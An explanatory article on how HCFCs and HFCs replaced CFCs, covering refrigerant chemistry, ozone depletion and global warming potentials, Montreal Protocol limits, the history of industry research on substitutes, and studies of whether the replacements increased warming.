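# Substitutes with their own harms: HCFCs, HFCs, the Kigali Amendment and unleaded gasoline

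## What are CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs, and how is their harm measured?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases made of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. From the 1930s manufacturers used them in refrigerators and air conditioners, and later in aerosol cans, insulating foams and solvents. CFCs last for decades in the air, warm the climate, and destroy ozone in the stratosphere, the layer roughly 10 to 50 km up where ozone filters out most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Their first replacements, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), also contain hydrogen, which makes them break down sooner, so less of their chlorine reaches the ozone layer. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which came next, contain no chlorine and do not attack ozone, but many are strong greenhouse gases. According to the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), companies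 developed first HCFCs and then HFCs in response to controls under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits ozone-depleting substances. In 2016 the treaty's members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which cuts HFCs as well.

In chemicals policy, replacing a harmful substance with one that proves as harmful or worse is called regrettable substitution. Oil refiners risked this when they took lead out of gasoline and had to find other ways to stop engines from knocking. Whether a replacement counts as regrettable depends partly on which harm is measured, since a gas can be much better than the one it replaces for the ozone layer but only slightly better, or no better, for the climate.

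### What a refrigerant does

A refrigerator moves heat from a cold cabinet into a warmer room, and the refrigerant is the fluid that carries it. Liquid refrigerant enters a coil inside the cabinet at low pressure and boils there, drawing heat from the surrounding air. A compressor then squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the room. In a second coil, outside the cabinet, the vapour releases heat and condenses. The liquid passes through a narrow valve, which lowers its pressure and temperature, and returns to the first coil. An air conditioner works the same way, moving heat from a room to the outdoors.

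A refrigerant has to boil below the temperature that the cold side must reach, at a pressure that ordinary pipes can hold. CFC-12, once the standard gas in household refrigerators, boils at about −30 °C at normal air pressure. A refrigerant also has to survive years of compression and heat in contact with oil and metal. And because equipment leaks, often in kitchens, cars and shops, it should be neither toxic nor flammable. Propane boils at about the same temperature as HCFC-22, the most common HCFC, but it burns. CFCs met all of these demands, which largely explains their success. Their stability also made them harmful, because it kept them from reacting in the lower atmosphere as well as inside compressors.

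### How the molecule decides the harm

The number in each name encodes the molecule's formula. From right to left, the digits give the number of fluorine atoms, the number of hydrogen atoms plus one, and the number of carbon atoms minus one. Chlorine atoms fill any remaining bonds on the carbon atoms, and a leading zero is dropped. HCFC-22 (in full, 022) therefore has two fluorine atoms, one hydrogen, one carbon and one chlorine. A letter at the end, as in HFC-134a, distinguishes molecules that have the same atoms arranged differently. Engineers often write "R-", for refrigerant, in place of the family name.

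Chlorine does the damage to ozone. A CFC molecule drifts up unchanged until, in the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks a bond between carbon and chlorine and frees a chlorine atom. In its simplest form the reaction then runs in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom unchanged, so it can destroy another ozone molecule. Doc Brown's *Advanced Level Organic Chemistry*, a teaching site, gives the usual estimate that each chlorine atom destroys 100,000 ozone molecules. At any moment, most stratospheric chlorine is in "reservoir" gases, such as hydrogen chloride, which do not themselves attack ozone. WMO's *Twenty Questions* (2022) explains that reactions on the surfaces of polar stratospheric clouds turn these gases back into reactive chlorine, which is why the worst ozone losses occur over Antarctica. Fluorine atoms could in principle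 destroy ozone in a similar cycle, but they quickly form hydrogen fluoride, whose strong bond keeps the fluorine from reacting further.

Fluorine makes these gases strong greenhouse gases. Carbon-fluorine bonds absorb infrared radiation at wavelengths of around 8 to 12 micrometres, where water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb little, so even a small amount of a fluorinated gas traps heat that would otherwise escape to space. *Summary of Abundances, Lifetimes, ODPs, REs, GWPs, and GTPs* (Burkholder, Hodnebrog and colleagues, 2022) lists the effect of one extra part per billion as 0.358 watts per square metre for CFC-12 and 0.0000133 for carbon dioxide, which makes CFC-12 about 27,000 times as strong per molecule. HCFCs and HFCs also have carbon-fluorine bonds, so removing the chlorine removes the threat to ozone but leaves much of the warming.

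What hydrogen changes is how long the gas survives. Sunlight in the lower atmosphere produces hydroxyl (OH), a reactive fragment of the water molecule, which can pull a hydrogen atom off a passing gas and start its breakdown. CFCs have no hydrogen for it to take. For HCFC-22, Burkholder and colleagues calculate that hydroxyl in the lower atmosphere acting alone would give the gas a lifetime of 13 years, while losses in the stratosphere alone would give it 120. Rates of removal add up, so the lifetimes combine as reciprocals:

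1/τ(total) = 1/τ(lower atmosphere) + 1/τ(stratosphere)

Including a small loss to the oceans, HCFC-22's atmospheric lifetime is 11.6 years. Only about a tenth of the HCFC-22 that leaks out breaks down in the stratosphere, where its chlorine can damage ozone. Nearly all CFC-11, the reference gas for ozone damage, breaks down there.

A compound can contain hydrogen and still last a long time in the atmosphere. HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, has one hydrogen and three fluorines on a single carbon. Hydroxyl removes it so slowly that EFCTC's *Fluorocarbons Molecules* (2018), a data sheet from the European fluorocarbon industry, lists its lifetime as 222 years. Hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), a newer family that industry developed to replace HFCs, have a double bond between two carbon atoms that hydroxyl readily attacks. They last only days or weeks, though some of their breakdown products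 last far longer.

### Lifetime, ODP and GWP

A gas's atmospheric lifetime is the time it takes for a single release to shrink to about 37% (1/e) of its starting amount. CFC-12 has a lifetime of 102 years, so a little more than a third of any release is still in the air a century later. Less than a thousandth of a release of HCFC-22 remains after the same period.

Ozone depletion potential (ODP) is the ozone that a kilogram of a gas destroys, relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. Scientists estimate it with atmospheric models or with a shorter formula. For a gas whose only ozone-destroying element is chlorine, the formula is

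ODP = (n/3) × (f/f₁₁) × (τ/τ₁₁) × (M₁₁/M)

where n is the number of chlorine atoms in the molecule (CFC-11 has three), f the fraction of the gas that has released its chlorine in a given part of the stratosphere, τ the lifetime, M the molecular mass, and the subscript 11 marks the values for CFC-11. HCFC-22 has a third as many chlorine atoms and less than a quarter of the lifetime, but its molecules are lighter, so a kilogram contains more of them. Those factors alone multiply to about 0.12. HCFC-22 also releases its chlorine more slowly once it reaches the stratosphere, and Burkholder and colleagues arrive at 0.038.

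Global warming potential (GWP) compares a kilogram of a gas with a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The unit of comparison is radiative forcing (RF), the change that a gas makes to the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre, added up over a chosen number of years H:

GWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ RF(gas, t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ RF(CO₂, t) dt

For a gas that decays at a steady rate, the upper integral is a·τ·(1 − e^(−H/τ)), where a is the initial forcing from one kilogram, τ is the gas's lifetime and H is the time horizon. It stops growing once the gas is gone. The lower integral keeps growing because part of any release of carbon dioxide stays in the air for many centuries.

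A gas's 20-year and 100-year GWPs differ when its warming builds up at a different rate from carbon dioxide's. HCFC-22 does about 82% of its warming within 20 years and practically all of it within 100, so its cumulative warming grows by about a fifth between the two dates, while carbon dioxide's grows 3.7-fold. Its GWP therefore falls from 5,610 over 20 years to 1,910 over 100, in Burkholder and colleagues' tables. CFC-12, which has a lifetime of about 100 years, has nearly the same GWP over both periods (12,700 and 12,500), while the GWP of CFC-13, which has a lifetime of 640 years, rises from 12,400 to 16,300.

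The choice of time horizon can change how good a substitute looks. Over 100 years, a kilogram of HCFC-22 causes about 30% as much warming as a kilogram of CFC-11, but over 20 years it causes about 65% as much. Physics does not determine which horizon is right, and the Protocol, like most climate policy, uses the 100-year value by convention.

Multiplying the mass of a gas by its GWP gives its CO₂-equivalent, so amounts of different gases can be added together. For a blend, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) averages the components' GWPs, weighted by mass. R-410A, a common air-conditioning refrigerant, is half HFC-32 (GWP 675) and half HFC-125 (GWP 3,500), so its GWP is 2,088. A one-kilogram leak of R-410A therefore counts as a little over two tonnes of carbon dioxide.

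The table's ODPs and GWPs come from the annexes to *The Montreal Protocol* (1987), as later amended, wherever the treaty lists a value. The treaty's GWPs come from the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The lifetimes for HFC-32, HFC-125 and HFC-23 come from EFCTC. The lifetime for HFC-134a and the entries for HFO-1234yf are commonly used rounded values. The other lifetimes come from Burkholder and colleagues.

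| Gas | Composition | Lifetime | ODP | 100-year GWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | CCl₃F | 52 years | 1.0 | 4,750 |
| CFC-12 | CCl₂F₂ | 102 years | 1.0 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | CHClF₂ | 11.6 years | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HFC-134a | CH₂FCF₃ | about 14 years | 0 | 1,430 |
| HFC-32 | CH₂F₂ | 5.2 years | 0 | 675 |
| R-410A | HFC-32 and HFC-125, half each by mass | 5.2 and 28.2 years | 0 | 2,088 |
| HFC-23 | CHF₃ | 222 years | 0 | 14,800 |
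| HFO-1234yf | CH₂=CFCF₃ | days to weeks | 0 | below 1 (no Protocol value) |
| Propane | C₃H₈ | about 15 days | 0 | far below 1 (no Protocol value) |

Substitutes that do less damage to the ozone layer do not always cause less warming. Switching from CFC-12 to HFC-134a in refrigerators cut the ODP to zero and the GWP by 87%, while switching from HCFC-22 to R-410A in air conditioners cut the ODP from 0.055 to zero but raised the GWP by about 15%. The ODP of zero for HFCs slightly understates their harm, since the WMO says they have a minor effect on stratospheric ozone.

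Burkholder and colleagues give newer values, which raise the 100-year GWP of CFC-11 from 4,750 to 6,410 and that of CFC-12 from 10,900 to 12,500, and lower the ODP of CFC-12 from 1.0 to 0.75. The changes come partly from better laboratory data and partly from a change in method, as the newer GWPs count the extra carbon dioxide that land and sea release when a gas warms the surface. Revisions can also lower a GWP. EFCTC shows that of HFC-23 falling from 14,800 in the IPCC's 2007 report to 12,400 in its 2013 report. Burkholder and colleagues put the uncertainty in any single figure at typically 30 to 60%. The full 2026 edition of the ozone assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page. The treaty's own numbers change only when its members vote to change them, which gives governments and companies a fixed basis for counting.

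GWP also omits some climate effects. The standard values count the warming from a CFC's own absorption, but not that the CFC cools the planet somewhat by destroying ozone, which is itself a greenhouse gas. GWP also compares refrigerants by the kilogram, but one may need a larger charge than another, or more power to do the same cooling. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the Protocol, noted in February 2026 that most of the cooling sector's emissions come from electricity use.

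### What the Montreal Protocol limits

The Protocol, adopted in 1987 and in force since 1989, limits each country's production and consumption of the listed substances. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, excluding amounts the country destroys and feedstock, the gas that factories use up in making other chemicals. To add up different gases, a country multiplies the mass of each by its ODP or, for HFCs, by its GWP. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex C*, the list of HCFCs, countries must use the highest ODP where it gives a range and count the GWP of an HCFC as zero if none is listed. The limits apply to new supply, so they do not cover the bank, which is the gas already inside equipment and foams. That gas can leak for decades after production stops.

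Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the original substances per person a year have later deadlines. They are called "Article 5 parties", after the article that grants the delay. Richer members pay into a Multilateral Fund that helps these countries with the cost of changing over. Members can change the treaty by adjustment or by amendment. An adjustment tightens the timetable for substances already on the list and binds every member without a new ratification. An amendment adds substances or duties and binds only the countries that ratify it. Members used both in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992, and in 2007 they used an adjustment to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs. The preamble to the *Montreal Protocol* mentions the "potential climatic effects" of ozone-depleting substances, but HFCs do not deplete ozone and were not on the list, so controlling them took an amendment.

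## Why were HCFCs and HFCs chosen to replace CFCs?

Chemical companies chose HCFCs and HFCs because these gases are chemically similar to CFCs and can do many of the same jobs in similar equipment. Chemists had identified most of the candidates by the late 1970s, but companies did little to develop them until governments seemed likely to restrict CFCs. In developed countries, HCFCs and HFCs replaced only about a fifth of the CFCs that users would otherwise have bought. Other fluids, equipment that leaked less and different ways of doing the same jobs accounted for the rest.

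### The search for alternatives

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that chlorine from CFCs could significantly reduce stratospheric ozone. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, sold CFCs as Freon and owned more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile it urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the science.

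Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, explained in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) that any competent chemist could name a couple of dozen HCFCs and HFCs that might replace CFCs. DuPont, the British company ICI and other producers found possible ways to make them and began measuring properties such as vapour pressure. In 1979 DuPont reported that the compounds were possible in principle but all had serious problems. It said they would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research.

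Research on alternatives soon stopped. In 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending its limits on CFCs from aerosols to other uses, but the incoming Reagan administration had little interest in the plan. Reports from the National Academy of Sciences in 1982 and 1983 also lowered the expected ozone loss from 16% in an earlier report to 2–4%. Parson says DuPont and the other producers ended their research within a year of the threat of regulation receding. Richard Heckert, a senior DuPont executive, later wrote that "the substitutes could never hope to compete because they were more expensive."

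In 1985 British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. CFC sales were growing again by then, because demand for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the loss of aerosols. Two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began modelling the effect of this growth in June 1986 and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September DuPont came out in favour of international limits, but it had little new to offer in place of CFCs. At an EPA workshop in mid-1986 it had repeated its 1979 assessment, having done no research on alternatives since.

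The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and required developed countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, published a new review of ozone measurements, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. According to Smith (1998), the company went on making CFCs in both developed and developing countries while it tried to introduce substitutes.

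Producers also had to test whether the new gases were safe to breathe. Animal studies of long-term exposure take years, so more than a dozen competing companies shared the work and the cost through the Programme for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicity Testing, which they set up within months of the Protocol. They began with HFC-134a and HCFC-123, a candidate for large chillers and foams. HFC-134a showed low toxicity. HCFC-123 caused benign tumours in rats, and producers lowered their recommended exposure limit for workers.

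### Why HCFC-22 and HFC-134a led

HCFC-22 had an advantage because manufacturers had used it in air conditioners for decades, so factories, safety data and trained technicians already existed. World emissions of HCFC-22 were 217,000 tonnes in 1990, according to *HFCs and PFCs* (Campbell, Shende and colleagues, 2005), a chapter of a special report by the IPCC and the Protocol's technical panel. The chapter's figures for HCFC-141b, a new gas for blowing insulating foam, rise from zero in 1990 to 25,400 tonnes in 1995.

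HCFC-22 boils at about −41 °C, more than ten degrees below CFC-12, so it works at higher pressure. That suited air conditioners and commercial freezers, but not household refrigerators designed around CFC-12. HFC-134a has an ozone depletion potential of zero. It does not burn in normal use and boils at −26 °C, close to CFC-12's −30 °C, so engineers could keep the basic design of a refrigerator or a car air conditioner.

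Manufacturers switching to HFC-134a still had to change the lubricant. Some of the oil in a compressor leaves with the refrigerant and has to circulate back, which works best if the two liquids mix. CFC-12 mixes with mineral oil but HFC-134a hardly does, so they turned to synthetic oils, mostly polyalkylene glycols in cars and polyol esters in refrigerators. These oils absorb moisture from the air, so assembly lines had to keep parts drier and systems needed different drying agents. Car makers also changed hoses and seals.

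The factories had to change more. Producers made CFC-12 in a single step from carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride:

CCl₄ + 2HF → CCl₂F₂ + 2HCl

One common route to HFC-134a starts from trichloroethylene and takes two steps:

CCl₂=CHCl + 3HF → CF₃CH₂Cl + 2HCl

CF₃CH₂Cl + HF → CF₃CH₂F + HCl

The second step needs a catalyst and high temperatures, and it converts only part of the material on each pass, so the plant has to separate and recycle the rest. Maxwell and Briscoe report that each substitute required investments of hundreds of millions of dollars. Producers expected to charge five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Buyers of refrigerators and air conditioners could absorb the increase because the refrigerant was only a small part of the machine's price.

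### What replaced the rest

Most former CFC use went to neither family. Campbell and colleagues estimate that HFCs replaced about 8% of projected CFC use in developed countries and HCFCs about 12%. Users eliminated the remaining 80% by controlling emissions, cutting particular uses, or switching to other fluids and to not-in-kind alternatives, which do the same job in a different way. The shares varied widely between uses:

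| Use of CFCs | Share that HCFCs and HFCs replaced | Main other replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 30% | Less leakage, recycling, smaller charges, hydrocarbons, ammonia |
| Closed-cell foam, such as insulation | below 45–50% | Hydrocarbons, carbon dioxide |
| Open-cell foam, such as cushions | 15% | Water, hydrocarbons |
| Aerosols other than medical inhalers | 3% | Hydrocarbons, other dispensers |
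| Other uses, mainly solvents | 3% | Processes without cleaning, water-based cleaning, chlorinated solvents |

These figures date from around 2000 and are shares of the CFCs that countries would have used without controls, so a higher forecast of CFC growth makes the share replaced by HCFCs and HFCs smaller. Campbell and colleagues do not say how much of the 80% came from leak reduction, other fluids or uses that ended.

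Aerosols were the first products to move away from CFCs. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large American maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs as propellants, and other companies followed. Consumers were already turning away from CFC sprays, and the switch put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Spray makers could use propane and butane, which are flammable but cheap, or replace the pressurised can with a pump, a stick or a roll-on. The market changed too quickly for DuPont to introduce a less harmful propellant of its own. Asthma inhalers were harder to change because they need a propellant that patients can safely breathe. In 2002 medical aerosols still used about 8,000 tonnes of CFCs worldwide, along with 4,000 tonnes of HFCs.

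Electronics companies used CFC-113 to wash flux off circuit boards after soldering. Flux cleans the metal so that solder will stick to it. Petroferm, a small Florida company, was among the first to offer another solvent, and The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* described it as one entrant in a race set off by the treaty and DuPont's decision. Other manufacturers washed boards with water or used "no-clean" fluxes, which leave so little residue that the boards don't need washing. Where companies kept using solvents, better equipment could cut consumption by as much as 80% in some applications, according to IPCC's *Safeguarding the Ozone Layer and the Global Climate System* (2005). Campbell and colleagues put emissions of CFC-113 at 215,000 tonnes in 1990 and 2,700 in 2000, a fall of almost 99%.

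Alternatives to fluorinated gases could also be unsafe. For cleaning, they included older chlorinated solvents and n-propyl bromide, and the IPCC advised caution about any solvent whose toxicity researchers had not fully assessed.

In 1989 the Montreal Protocol's technical experts concluded that HCFCs and HFCs would be necessary for "substantial and timely reductions" in CFCs. By 1998 they were reporting rapid progress in technologies that used no fluorocarbons. Some options that looked clean and practical by the late 1990s, especially in refrigeration, had therefore not been ready when countries began to cut CFCs.

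### Did substitutes or regulation come first?

Historians and political scientists disagree about whether the substitutes made the Montreal Protocol possible or the prospect of a treaty led companies to develop them. Pielke argues in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that technology enabled political action "and vice versa". DuPont's early work is part of the evidence that technology came first. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that the company identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. DuPont then applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives immediately before and after the signing of the Protocol.

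Maxwell and Briscoe suggest that producers also had a commercial motive. After aerosol makers switched away from CFCs, US producers had too much capacity, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. The substitutes would be speciality chemicals with fewer competitors and better margins. But customers would not pay several times more for them while CFCs remained on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs.

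Parson told Grist that the crucial technical advances all came after governments had agreed to cut CFCs by half, and that companies pursued them because of the coming restrictions. American producers had accepted something close to a freeze in 1986, but they protested throughout the negotiations that they had never agreed to cuts of 50% and that the alternatives were unproven. Parson says there had been no major breakthrough in any large application even by March 1988. He traces the story that DuPont had a secret substitute to a 1993 paper that drew on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor.

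The two accounts partly concern different stages of development. By 1980 DuPont had candidate molecules and at least one patented process, but it lacked tested products and large factories. Campbell and colleagues agree that most uses had no commercially available alternative in 1987. The timing of the research supports Parson's account. Companies knew of the candidates throughout, yet they stopped work when the threat of regulation faded around 1980 and resumed it only when the threat returned in 1986.

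Early research on substitutes made the treaty easier to negotiate. Maxwell and Briscoe write that the case for a phase-out became much stronger once industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years. The view that technology came before regulation also fits aerosols better than refrigerants, since spray makers could buy other propellants before any national ban.

DuPont's motives are hard to establish from the dates. Parson attributes the industry's change of position in 1986 to the scientific evidence of risk, while Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to profit. But DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years and the EPA wanted ten, so if the company hoped to profit from the change, it was not trying to force a quick one.

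### How HCFCs became temporary

In London in 1990, the Protocol's members agreed to phase out CFCs completely. They labelled HCFCs "transitional substances" and required countries to report data on them, but set no binding limits. In a separate resolution, they asked governments to use HCFCs only where no better option existed, and to end that use by 2040, or by 2020 if possible.

Binding limits came in Copenhagen in 1992. From 1996, each developed country had to keep its HCFC consumption, weighted by ODP, below

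HCFC consumption in 1989 + 3.1% of CFC consumption in 1989

The limit on HCFCs left plenty of room because it was weighted by ozone depletion potential (ODP), which is low for HCFCs. Countries could add HCFCs equal to 3.1% of their ODP-weighted CFC use in 1989. A country that had used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 that year could add 31 ODP-weighted tonnes of HCFCs, or about 560 actual tonnes of HCFC-22. Members lowered the percentage to 2.8% in 1995. Developed countries had to phase out HCFCs by 2030, while developing countries had no limit until 2016 and had until 2040 to phase them out.

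By the early 2000s those later deadlines looked too generous. Campbell and colleagues found that developing countries' production of HCFC-22, leaving out feedstock, had grown by 20,000 tonnes a year between 1997 and 2001. In September 2007 the members adopted a faster schedule:

| Year | Developed countries | Article 5 parties |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 75% cut | no limit yet |
| 2013 | 75% cut | freeze at the 2009–2010 average |
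| 2015 | 90% cut | 10% cut |
| 2020 | 99.5% cut | 35% cut |
| 2025 | 99.5% cut | 67.5% cut |
| 2030 | full phase-out | 97.5% cut |
| 2040 | full phase-out | full phase-out |

The small remainders, 0.5% in developed countries and an average of 2.5% a year in Article 5 parties, are mainly for servicing existing equipment. Some countries plan to finish early. Rwanda's targets for 2015, 2020 and 2025 match the table, but it aims for a complete phase-out by 2030, according to The New Times.

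HCFC levels in the air have begun to fall. *A decrease in radiative forcing and equivalent effective chlorine* (Western, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) found that the warming from HCFCs and the ozone-depleting chlorine they contribute both peaked in 2021, five years earlier than the latest projection. At the peak, HCFCs added 61.75 milliwatts per square metre to the planet's energy balance, about 1% of the warming from all long-lived greenhouse gases according to NOAA's *A class of ozone-depleting chemicals is declining, thanks to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). Luke Western, who led the study, credited the decline to the Montreal Protocol, tighter national rules and companies that acted before the ban (ScienceAlert, *'Huge Global Success'*).

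Atmospheric HCFCs have fallen only slightly so far, and leaks from the bank will keep the decline slow. Cooling Post's *Significant reduction in atmospheric HCFCs* puts the drop between 2021 and 2023 at less than 1%. It also reports projections that the warming from HCFCs will return to its 1980 level in 2082, and that the chlorine from them will do so in 2087. Emissions of HCFC-141b, however, rose between 2017 and 2021, and researchers have not established why.

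The phase-out also exempts feedstock. When governments agreed to this, they expected factories to lose only about 0.5% of the material to the air and to need less of it over time. But feedstock use of ozone-depleting substances, including HCFCs and carbon tetrachloride, grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to an April 2026 study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The study estimated losses at about 3.6%. It projects that if emissions continue at current rates, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover about seven years late, around 2073.

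## Did the replacements make global warming worse?

Replacing CFCs with HFCs reduced warming, because CFCs are much stronger greenhouse gases and most CFC use ended without another fluorinated gas taking its place. Replacing HCFCs with HFCs often increased warming, because the most common HFC blends have higher global warming potentials than HCFC-22. Demand for cooling grew so quickly that total HFC emissions kept rising. In 2009, researchers calculated that without new limits, HFCs could add as much warming by 2050 as 6 to 13 years of growth in carbon dioxide.

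### Warming per kilogram

On the Protocol's 100-year global warming potentials (1,430 for HFC-134a and 10,900 for CFC-12), a kilogram of HFC-134a causes 87% less warming than a kilogram of CFC-12, so HFC-134a emissions would have to reach 7.6 times the tonnage of CFC-12 to cause as much warming. In *The large contribution of projected HFC emissions to future climate forcing*, Velders, Fahey and colleagues (2009) assumed that a car's air conditioner loses 1.4 kg of HFC-134a over the car's 15-year life. That is equivalent to 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 15 tonnes for the same mass of CFC-12.

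HCFC-22 has a GWP of only 1,810, so a replacement could more easily be worse. R-410A, which replaced it in air conditioners, has a GWP about 15% higher. Shops and supermarkets often chose R-404A, a blend of HFC-143a, HFC-125 and a little HFC-134a. Its GWP is more than twice that of HCFC-22. But some shops had used R-502, a blend containing CFC-115, and for them R-404A was a small improvement.

| Use | Old gas (GWP) | HFC replacement (GWP) | Change per kilogram |
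|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators, car air conditioners | CFC-12 (10,900) | HFC-134a (1,430) | −87% |
| Air conditioners | HCFC-22 (1,810) | R-410A (2,088) | +15% |
| Commercial refrigeration | HCFC-22 (1,810) | R-404A (3,922) | +117% |
| Commercial refrigeration | R-502 (about 4,660) | R-404A (3,922) | −16% |
| Insulating foam | HCFC-141b (725) | HFC-245fa (1,030) | +42% |

Velders and colleagues used a DuPont analysis of what had replaced HCFCs in developed countries. The replacements for HCFC-22 were 55% R-410A, 35% R-404A and 10% alternatives without fluorocarbons. Based on the Protocol's global warming potentials, that mix causes 39% more warming than the HCFC-22 it replaced. The switch was better for the climate in foam making, where alternatives without fluorocarbons replaced half of the HCFC-141b. Across the three main HCFCs, the increase is about 24%.

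The result for air conditioners also depends on the time horizon. Over 20 years, the IPCC's 2007 report gave HCFC-22 a GWP of 5,160, while its values for the two gases in R-410A average 4,340. R-410A therefore causes about 16% less warming than HCFC-22 over 20 years, but about 15% more over 100 years. HFC-125, which makes up half of the blend, stays in the air more than twice as long as HCFC-22, so more of its warming comes later.

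### Leaks, charge size and electricity

Comparing gases by the kilogram assumes that the old and new machines lose the same amount of refrigerant and use the same amount of electricity. A fuller comparison adds up both sources of warming over a machine's life:

CO₂-equivalent = (refrigerant lost × GWP) + (electricity used × CO₂ per kilowatt-hour)

If an air conditioner loses 13% less R-410A than an older machine lost HCFC-22, its refrigerant causes no more warming than the older machine's did. The reduction could come from a smaller refrigerant charge or tighter joints. Velders and colleagues assumed no such improvement. They reasoned that leakage depends on the type of equipment and not on the compound, so they assumed that 13% of the gas in existing equipment escapes each year for both HCFC-22 and the components of R-410A.

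An air conditioner's electricity use can affect the climate more than the choice between HCFC-22 and R-410A. Suppose a home unit holds 1 kg of refrigerant and uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year for 15 years, on a grid that emits half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Its electricity causes 7.5 tonnes of emissions. If the whole charge escapes once, R-410A adds 0.28 tonnes of CO₂-equivalent more than HCFC-22 would, which the unit can offset by using about 4% less electricity. If the unit leaks 13% of its charge every year and is regularly refilled, about 2 kg escapes over its life, and it has to use about 7% less electricity to offset the difference. On a cleaner grid, the refrigerant accounts for a larger share of total emissions.

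Emissions from manufacturing can also change the comparison. For every 100 kg of HCFC-22, a plant without controls typically produces 1.5 to 4 kg of the by-product HFC-23, which has a GWP of 14,800. Venting about 2 kg of it adds enough warming to cancel HCFC-22's advantage over R-410A. Plants can capture and destroy HFC-23, but WMO reported in 2022 that global emissions were as much as eight times larger than expected. Ending the use of HCFC-22 as a refrigerant does not end these emissions, because factories still make it as a feedstock.

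### How much did CFCs warm the climate?

Global warming potentials (GWPs) leave out the cooling that CFCs cause by destroying ozone. If that cooling cancelled most of the warming from CFCs, replacing them with HFCs had a smaller climate benefit than GWPs imply. Scientists have debated the size of this cooling since the 1990s.

Recent estimates of the warming caused by CFCs and related gases vary widely. Sigmond, Polvani and colleagues (2023), in *Large contribution of ozone-depleting substances to global and Arctic warming*, attributed 30% of human-caused warming between 1955 and 2005 to these gases. The IPCC's 2021 report put their net forcing in 2019 at about 0.17 watts per square metre. Also in 2021, Morgenstern and colleagues estimated 0.09 watts per square metre for 2010. A study using a single climate model, UKESM1, found a net cooling of 0.18 watts per square metre.

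Friedel, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming the substantial contribution of ozone-depleting halocarbon emissions to global warming*, traced much of the disagreement to how much ozone each model destroys. They used six climate models that simulate ozone chemistry. For each model, they compared runs that followed historical emissions with runs that held CFCs and related gases at their 1950 levels. The difference, which is the gases' effect on temperature, ranged from 0.2 °C of cooling to 0.2 °C of warming across the models. UKESM1, one of the two models that showed cooling, destroyed far more ozone than observations support.

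The researchers then plotted each model's net forcing against its loss of stratospheric ozone and fitted a straight line:

net forcing = a + b × change in stratospheric ozone

Here a is the forcing if the gases destroyed no ozone, about 0.40 watts per square metre, and b is the slope of the line. Putting the observed change in ozone into the equation gave a net forcing of about 0.2 for 2014 (range 0.12 to 0.28), so ozone loss had cancelled about half of the direct warming. Friedel and colleagues also averaged the models' temperature results, giving more weight to models that matched the observed ozone. They found that the gases had warmed the surface by 0.11 to 0.14 °C between the decades around 1960 and 2000, about 20% of all warming over that period.

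Friedel and colleagues think some earlier estimates were too low because they used all the ozone between the ground and space. That total includes ozone in the lower atmosphere, which increased for other reasons, mainly pollution from traffic and industry. When they repeated their calculation with total ozone, the net forcing fell to 0.15. Their method is also limited, because it fits a line through only six models and because ozone observations from before the 1980s are sparse, so the longer record depends partly on a model.

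Other researchers find an even smaller effect. Western, Shine and Collins (2026), in *The Net Effective Radiative Forcing From Ozone-Depleting Substances and Its Uncertainty*, ran a simplified climate model 100,000 times with different assumptions. They estimated a direct forcing of 0.35 for 2019 but a net forcing of 0.11, with a range from −0.02 to 0.26 and a 92% chance that the true value is above zero. They also counted an effect on methane. When there is less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the lower atmosphere and produces more hydroxyl, which removes methane. The preprint *Indirect climate forcing from ozone depleting substances* (2025), which included this effect, found a net forcing "consistent with zero".

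Friedel and colleagues accept that the methane effect could lower their estimate by up to 0.06 watts per square metre, to about 0.14. Western and colleagues fitted their simplified model to the IPCC's estimate of ozone cooling, which Friedel and colleagues argue is distorted by models with too much ozone loss. The two studies' ranges overlap and both best estimates are above zero, so CFCs and related gases probably warmed the climate overall, though by less than their GWPs imply.

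The switch from CFC-12 to HFC-134a still looks good for the climate after this correction. If ozone loss cancelled half of CFC-12's warming, CFC-12 would have an effective GWP of 5,450, and HFC-134a would still cause 74% less warming per kilogram. Western and colleagues found that CFC-12 and HCFC-22 together contributed 0.18 watts per square metre, more than the net total for all the gases. Many of the other gases caused little net warming, so replacing them may have done much less for the climate.

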